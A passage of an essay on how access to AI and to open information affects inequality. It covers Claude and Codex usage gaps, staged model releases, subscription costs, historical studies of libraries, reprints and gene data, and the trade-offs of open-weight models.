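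People in richer countries use AI more. The Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, found far more use per person in places such as Israel, Singapore and the United States than in poor countries. Imas (February 2026) saw little sign that poorer countries were catching up. However, the index covers only Claude, so it would understate AI use in a country where most people had chosen a different chatbot. People have also come to use Claude for somewhat more varied work. Anthropic (2026) reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations in February 2026, down from 24% in November 2025.

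The gaps are much larger for agents than for chatbots. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed OpenAI's records up to June 2026 for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work. It measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| | People who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of all output |
|---|---|---|
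| Personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Company accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | nearly all | 99.8% |

Among personal accounts, fewer than one person in a hundred used the agent, yet it produced about a sixth of all the output. The average Codex user therefore got at least 20 times as much work out of OpenAI's models as the average person who only chatted, if tokens are a fair measure of work. (They may not be, since agents write a lot that nobody reads.)

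OpenAI's staff know Codex well and can use it as much as they like, so their usage may show how other offices will use it in a year or two. The number of people using Codex each week rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If agents follow the S-shaped adoption curve of earlier technologies, the gap between people whose employers provide agents and everyone else will probably grow before it shrinks.

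### What a subscription buys

OpenAI's personal plans range from free to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month at launch. Imas cites a calculation that Pro would cost 38.6 months of income in low-income countries. The figure makes sense if it covers a full year's subscription, which would imply an average income of about $62 a month.

An expensive AI plan can be worth buying for one person but not for another, even if it raises their output by the same percentage. Suppose a $200-a-month plan raises output by 15%, the average gain in the customer-support study. For someone who produces $5,000 worth of work a month, the extra output is worth $750, well above the plan's price. For someone who produces $62 worth, it's worth about $9, so even a $20 plan would lose that person money, though a free chatbot would help both.

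The best model isn't always much better than a more modest one. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on business cases that require analysis and written answers. Claude Fable 5, a very large model that Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 88.0%, while Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, scored 88.4%. A manager without access to Fable 5 would have been at no disadvantage on this test. The researchers suggest that Fable 5's strengths may lie in software engineering, where the difference could be large.

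How much AI a person can afford matters more with agents. A chatbot user can read only one answer at a time, so a larger allowance soon stops being useful. Agents can work in parallel, and more than 10% of Codex users run at least three at once at some point each week. In June 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much output as in November 2025. The fund L Rudolf L describes, which can rent a million times as much AI as an ordinary person, is still a long way off, but people can already pay to run a hundred agents instead of one. For now, they also need enough worthwhile tasks for the agents and enough time to check the results.

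### Models released first to selected organisations

For a while in 2026, the public could not get access to some of the strongest models at any price. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and this was presumably the model behind the two-month head start that Leicht described in late May. In June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The American government then temporarily interrupted the release under export controls over cybersecurity concerns. Most people therefore waited two to three months for a model of that class, plus the length of the interruption.

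The wait for GPT-6 Astra was much shorter. OpenAI began releasing it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), that paying ChatGPT users would have it "over the coming days". The company had judged that Astra could be critically dangerous in the hands of hackers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

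Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a test of whether models can recognise AI writing, appears to date Argon to 13 October. If ordinary customers first got access then, they waited about two weeks.

These waits are far shorter than the 15-year lag in the access-lag model, but AI also improves much faster than genetic technology would. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a firm with a two-month head start can give AI tasks about 1.4 times as long as its rivals can. Someone who is always a year behind, perhaps because she relies on an old free model or a lagging open-weight model, can give it tasks only an eighth as long as someone with the best model can.

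Safety restrictions and prices limit access for different people. A safety restriction keeps out a billionaire whose organisation isn't approved, and it may cover only dangerous uses. A lawyer, for example, loses nothing if the public version of Astra refuses to break into computers. But the approved organisations are more likely to be large companies than two-person start-ups, and they may also be able to use the model for ordinary business while others wait for access.

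A price restriction can last as long as the best model is expensive to run. OpenAI listed every paid ChatGPT plan from Plus upwards as getting Astra within days, but not the free plan. A cheap version of the same ability usually follows, but something better may be on sale by then, as with Sparrow's cameras.

### When the job no longer needs a person

In all of these studies, a person still does the job. Benzell and Myers point out that such experiments hold the workers and the work fixed, so they can't show what happens when employers redesign jobs or people move to new ones. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, who had no data on wages, said much the same about their customer-support study. In a passage quoted by Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), they warn that firms might respond by hiring more novices, or by developing AI that replaces the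 workers altogether.

With a 15% gain in productivity, 87 agents can handle the calls that used to need 100. If the number of calls doesn't grow, the company can dismiss 13 people and either keep the money it saves on wages or cut its prices. The remaining novices may be nearly as good as the veterans, which gives the company less reason to pay veterans extra. The performance gap could therefore shrink while the best workers' wages fall, the others' wages don't rise and the owners' profits grow.

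There is already some evidence that adding a person to an AI system can make the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found 171 comparisons that also tested AI on its own. On average, people working with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better, an employer who cared only about quality would have done well to leave the person out. Dividing the work between people and AI improved the results, so better organisation might keep people useful for longer.

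In a slow takeoff, AI's levelling effect could still help people who start with little. If AI let a worker without a degree do a graduate's job for ten years, and her employer paid her accordingly, she could buy shares before her labour lost its value. The trials provide fairly good evidence that AI could help her do the job. They don't show that employers will pay her more, and the usage data suggest that many people like her will start using AI late.

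The same measurements would be misleading after full automation. If the AI in the two-task example reached a skill of 36 at both tasks, the weaker and stronger workers would each produce 36, and in a trial AI would appear to have removed all inequality between them. But the employer could get the same output without either worker, and the income would go to the AI's owner.

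## Whether open access to information narrows the gap

An AI system earns its owner money partly because nobody else may copy it. But a trained model is a file that its developer could publish. The recipe for a drug and the method for scoring embryos are also information, which any number of people can use at once. Some people therefore think publication is the best way to stop the rich from keeping new technologies to themselves.

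### The case for openness

In *I support it only if it's open source*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) addresses people who fear that only billionaires and political leaders will get life extension or genetic enhancement. They usually have to choose between letting such a technology go ahead and trying to stop it. He suggests they instead support it on condition that its developers publish how it works and let others make it. Buterin is keener on technology than most of his intended readers, and expects life extension to become cheap quickly anyway.

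Much of Buterin's argument is about price. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a drug that costs $50 a year to make, and expects a million customers for ten years. It has to charge $150 a year to break even, and with a patent it can charge far more. If anyone may make the drug, competition pushes the price towards $50. He says medicines are often cheap to make once somebody has paid to develop them, as generic HIV drugs showed.

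Someone still has to provide the $1 billion. Buterin accepts that an open-source rule could slow progress by ruling out many ways of making money, though it could also speed it by letting people build on each other's work. A government could pay for the research, or buy an existing patent and let everyone use it.

Openness could also let people in poor countries become producers. Free medicine from abroad keeps a patient healthy, but it doesn't teach anyone nearby how to make it. An open design also protects users if the manufacturer disappears. In Sparrow's story, the child's brain implant stops working because nobody makes the batteries. Another firm could have made them from published plans.

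Supporters of genetic enhancement make a similar case for reproductive technology. They want governments to fund and publish the research, and companies to either publish their methods or license their patents widely. More clinics could then offer the same procedure and compete on price. They guess that even a strong genetic method need not cost more than $5,000 to $25,000 per embryo. They blame much of the current price of IVF on rules that require a doctor to supervise egg retrieval, and on fertility drugs priced far above what they cost to make. Some also want vouchers that parents could spend on any genetic service, so that the state would not choose anyone's genes.

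If these supporters are right about IVF, publishing the science would still leave the doctor rule in place. If they are wrong, and skilled work is the main cost, publishing wouldn't reduce that cost either. Competition between clinics might help a little in either case.

### Four kinds of openness

People use "open" for several different things, and each leaves the user with something else to find.

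| What is open | Example | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A free article on how egg cells mature | Training, and usually a laboratory |
| Designs | The recipe for a drug | A factory, and the legal right to use the recipe |
| Software or model weights | An AI model that anyone can download | Computing power and some skill |
| The service | A public clinic that charges nothing | Time, transport and a place in the queue |

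A patent discloses how an invention works but forbids others to make it. A free chatbot does nearly the reverse, because anyone can use it, but the company keeps the model to itself and can withdraw the service at any time.

Most of the evidence concerns the first kind of openness. Several times in the past 150 years, knowledge suddenly became easier to get in some places or on some subjects but not others, and economists have compared what happened next.

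### Libraries, reprints and genes

Between the 1880s and 1919 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 public libraries in American towns. Berkes and Nencka (2019), in *‘Novel’ Ideas*, compared towns that built one with towns that won preliminary approval but turned the money down. In a later version, *Knowledge Access*, they found that patenting in the library towns rose by 7% to 11% relative to the others over the next 20 years. Access to scientific books may explain this, but so may the chance to meet other readers. Towns that refused the money may also have differed from those that accepted it, for example in their willingness to pay for a library's upkeep.

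The expansion of the patent libraries is a cleaner test, because it changed access to technical documents and little else. Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to search the full text of American patents had to go to the patent office near Washington, hire someone to do it or visit a designated library. There were 20 of these libraries in 1975. The patent office then set out to have at least one in every state, and reached that goal in 1997. Existing libraries took on the role by adding the patents and training their staff.

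*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared the areas around new patent libraries with areas around similar libraries in the same state that held other government documents. Patenting within 15 miles of the patent libraries rose by 18%, or about three extra patents a year for every 100,000 people. Other ways of choosing the comparison areas gave estimates of 8% to 20%. The effect faded with distance, as expected if people had to travel to the library, and was strongest in chemistry, where patents contain the most useful detail. Most of the extra patents used technical words that were new to the area but already used elsewhere in the country, so local inventors seem to have picked up ideas from what they read.

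In their strictest test, Furman and colleagues compared areas that already had a patent library with areas that got one later. Patenting rose by about 13%, and only the gains for small firms and firms new to patenting were statistically significant. Large companies could presumably already afford to send someone to Washington. The service was also cheap. In a survey from the early 1990s, the average patent library spent about $57,000 a year on it, mostly on salaries.

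An experiment from the Second World War comes closer to comparing rich and poor. In 1942 the American government seized German-owned copyrights and began letting American publishers reprint German science books. Biasi and Moser (2017), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, followed 283 of these books in chemistry and mathematics. They had cost $43 on average, or more than $1,300 in 2016 after adjusting for wages, and the reprints were about 25% cheaper. One publisher sold Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry, which every organic chemist needed, for $400 a set instead of $2,000.

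Scientists writing in English soon cited the reprinted books much more. This might have been because they were publishing more papers, so Biasi and Moser compared the reprinted books with Swiss books on the same subjects, which the government couldn't seize because Switzerland was neutral. They also compared English-language citations with citations by authors writing in other languages, few of whom could easily get the reprints. Using both comparisons, they estimate that the programme raised English-language citations by 67%.

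By 1956 the reprints had reached libraries across the country, including some at poorer institutions, while the Swiss books were still concentrated at Yale and Chicago. In the published version of the study, Biasi and Moser (2021) conclude that lower prices let scientists at less affluent institutions do research they couldn't have done before. This is direct evidence that cheap information narrowed a gap between universities, though not necessarily between people from rich and poor families, since a professor at a poor college could still have come from a rich family.

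In a summary for the Cato Institute, Biasi and Moser report that the same price cut on reprinted books raised citations by 88% more in mathematics than in chemistry. Mathematicians need little besides books and paper, whereas chemists also need laboratories.

The fourth case is a restriction that ended. Around 2000, the company Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project were both sequencing human DNA. The public project put its results online within a day. Celera let anyone view its data for free and academics use them for research, but companies had to negotiate a licence to make products from them. These restrictions covered about 1,700 genes and ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it again, in 2002 or 2003.

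*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) found that by 2009 laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes, compared with 5.4% of the other genes sequenced in the same year as Celera's. This was partly because the public project had started with the genes that looked most important. After allowing for that, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and tests by 20% to 30%. Researchers also knew less about the genes released in 2003 than about those released in 2002, and the difference lasted for years. A single year of restriction seems to have caused a lasting delay of about a year in progress.

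Williams measured the amount of research and the number of tests, not which patients got the tests. Her result also doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera, because competition from Celera may have sped up the public project. The same caution applies to the German books. Reprinting a book can't affect whether it was written in the first place, but authors who expect to lose their copyrights in the next war might write less.

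Not every legal restriction has had such an effect. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had on average no important effect on later research. One possible reason is that anyone can read a gene's sequence in a patent application without signing anything, while people had to accept Celera's conditions before they could see its data. If so, having to negotiate before using an idea may matter more than whether somebody owns it.

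### Who makes use of free information

These experiments are good evidence that cheap information leads to more invention, and fair evidence that it helps small firms and poorer universities. They don't show whether the extra inventors grew up poor, but a study of American inventors by Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues suggests that most of them probably didn't. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half, even though by then anyone with an internet connection could read patents for free. Differences in early math scores explained less than half of that gap, and children were more likely to invent if they grew up around inventors.

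In 1970 the sociologists Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien proposed that as the mass media put out more information on a subject, people of higher status learn it faster than others, so the gap in knowledge between them grows. They called this the knowledge gap hypothesis. Suppose a health campaign raises the share of graduates who know about a new treatment from 10% to 60%, and the share of other people from 5% to 30%. Both groups are better informed, but the gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 30.

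Tichenor and his colleagues thought educated people read more easily, already knew more about most subjects and had more friends to discuss them with. They pointed to surveys from 1949 to 1965 that asked Americans whether people would ever reach the moon. Belief rose in every group, but much faster among those who had been to college. In 1975 they qualified the idea after finding smaller gaps on local disputes that affected a whole community, as a factory closing might.

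Later evidence supports half of the hypothesis. In 2009 Yoori Hwang and Se-Hoon Jeong combined decades of studies and found that educated people knew more, but that the gap was no larger for heavily publicised subjects and didn't generally grow over time. So free information may more often leave an existing gap about the same than widen it.

Online courses were a test of open access to something more valuable than news. From 2012, Harvard and MIT offered university courses that anyone could take for free. John Hansen and Justin Reich studied 68 of these courses and reported in 2015 that American participants tended to live in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the average American. Participants from better-off backgrounds were also more likely to finish. Both differences were larger for teenagers and young adults, whom a free course might have helped most.

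The pattern didn't fade as the courses became better known. In 2019, Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente looked at six years of data and found that growth had come almost entirely from the world's richer countries and that completion rates had not improved. In early trials, having students write briefly about why the course mattered to them, or about fitting in, greatly reduced the completion gap between students from poorer and richer countries. When a larger team tried such exercises in about 250 courses with more than 250,000 students, the benefits were much smaller and less reliable.

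Some poorer students still learned things from the free courses that they could not have learned otherwise. Free academic books also seem to reach a wider audience than books for sale. In *More Readers in More Places*, the librarian Gary Price (2021) relays an analysis which found that open-access books had more downloads and citations, a wider geographical spread of readers and more use among traditionally underserved people. Download counts don't measure what readers gained from the books, though.

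Free information can narrow a gap when it takes little effort to use and reaches people where they already are. The American children's programme *Sesame Street* is a good example. When it began in 1969, some areas had poor reception because of the frequency their local station used. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine found that young children in areas with good reception did better in primary school, especially in poorer places, but found no clear evidence that the benefit lasted into adult life. A chatbot that answers questions in plain language may be closer to *Sesame Street* than to an online course. That would fit the trials in which AI helped less educated people most.

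### Open AI models

An open-weight model is a model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, have been published by its developer. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer can't take it back. Developers often keep the training data and methods secret, so open-weight models usually fall short of what Buterin asks for, which ideally includes the process that produced the model.

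How much this helps depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In late 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed models by five to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, it used an index that combines many tests and put the average lag at about three months. That estimate is now a year old, and the lag can shrink or grow. It depends on a handful of companies, which could stop publishing their best work. Test scores may also make open models look closer than they are if developers train with popular tests in mind.

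If the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every four months, the best closed model can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as an open model three months behind it can, and about 45 times as long as one 22 months behind. Open access could therefore give everyone something close to the best AI, or only a model far behind it.

Even if open models had no lag, people would still need hardware to run them. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory, about 60 times what an ordinary laptop has. A server with eight of the best data-centre chips can hold them, but it costs a few hundred thousand dollars. People can store each parameter less precisely or use a smaller model, but either usually reduces quality somewhat.

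Most users don't need their own server because they can rent time on someone else's. For these users, openness works much as Buterin hopes. Any company with the hardware can offer the same open model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. This competition also limits what developers of closed models can charge. A person with $20 a month can rent a lot of help.

Publishing a model gives everyone access to the same AI worker, but a rich user, like the fund in L Rudolf L's argument, can still rent far more copies of it.

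Users also need to know what to ask for. The business owners in Kenya all got the same assistant, but those who were already doing well seem to have gained while the others lost ground. Setting up an open model, adapting it to a particular job and keeping it secure takes even more skill. A large company can hire people to do this, but a corner shop will probably use whatever is already on the owner's phone.

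### Publishing something dangerous

The main argument against openness is that it gives dangerous abilities to everyone. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse harmful requests, watch for abuse and block users. Once it has published the model, it can do none of these things, and people can remove the safeguards it trained in. Even if only one user in a million wanted to do serious harm, a model with 100 million users would have 100 such users.

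Buterin notes that giving everybody nuclear weapons would end nuclear inequality but would probably kill billions of people. Openness can also lead to competition that leaves nobody better off. If everyone could get plastic surgery, many people might spend money and risk their health to keep up, and then get used to a higher standard of beauty. The same problem arises with the job applicants' $20,000 enhancement.

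The obvious alternative to open access is a trustworthy gatekeeper who allows good uses and blocks bad ones, but Buterin doubts that many exist. Armies have some of the most dangerous uses for new technology and a poor record of restraining themselves. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme to develop them. Gatekeepers also tend to answer to national governments. A government may have good reason to ensure that all its own citizens get a technology, but no powerful body is responsible for ensuring that other countries get it too.

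He answers by sorting technologies by the kind of risk they pose. If a technology is so easy to abuse that only a locked laboratory seems safe, perhaps nobody should build it, and researchers should look for a safer way to the same end. If the worry is that a few people will use it to dominate everyone else, researchers should build it in the open. He adds that publishing a technology doesn't make every use of it legal. For instance, he wants climate-altering research to be open, while laws and treaties still limit what anyone may do to the atmosphere.

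That example is an easy case because a country can't hide that it is spraying particles into the sky. Somebody who misuses a downloaded model at home is much harder to catch, and an unenforceable law is a weak substitute for a safeguard. "Don't build it" also helps little once several companies have built it. Buterin's rule is most convincing for medicines and ordinary software, where misuse does limited damage and monopoly does a lot. He doesn't apply it to weapons, research that makes viruses more dangerous or superintelligent AI, which are all on his short list of technologies he would not want to push forward.

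When a developer restricts its strongest model to approved organisations, those organisations get a head start, whatever the reason for the restriction. People who argue for restrictions on safety grounds often leave this out. One compromise is to publish a model only after defenders have had time to prepare, perhaps a year later. This reduces the danger and gives everyone something useful, but it also makes the public's delayed access official policy, which matters in a fast-moving field.

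### When information isn't the scarce part

Open access to information helps most with products that are nearly all information, such as pills and software. Publishing that information could shorten the access lag from decades to a few years or less, and people who will never be rich would live longer and work better as a result.

Open access to information narrows the gap less when an enhancement also requires a clinic. Free polygenic scores and implant designs wouldn't make IVF or brain surgery cheap, because skilled people would still have to do the work. Open designs might help indirectly by letting engineers anywhere work on robots that could do some of it, but that depends on inventions that may not come.

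Open access to information does the least to narrow gaps that come from ownership. Suppose one family owns 1,000 robots and another owns one, and somebody publishes free software that doubles what a robot can produce. Both families can now have twice as much, but the first is still 1,000 times as rich as the second.

Open access may even help the first family stay on top. If an outsider had written that software and kept it secret, she could have charged both families for it and perhaps become richer than either. Once it is free, the gain goes to people who already own robots, in proportion to how many they have. The AI boom has made thousands of people rich because their employers had something that rivals couldn't copy. If the best models had been free from the start, the AI companies would probably have produced fewer billionaires, and more of the gains would have gone to customers and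 to the owners of chips, land and power stations.

Openness would similarly weaken the advantage that Trammell and Patel expect rich investors to have in companies built on secret technology, so the gap between the largest fortunes and the rest would widen more slowly. But more equal returns would also make it harder for investors to overtake one another. Open technology could therefore raise living standards a great deal and slow the concentration of wealth without changing how families rank by wealth.
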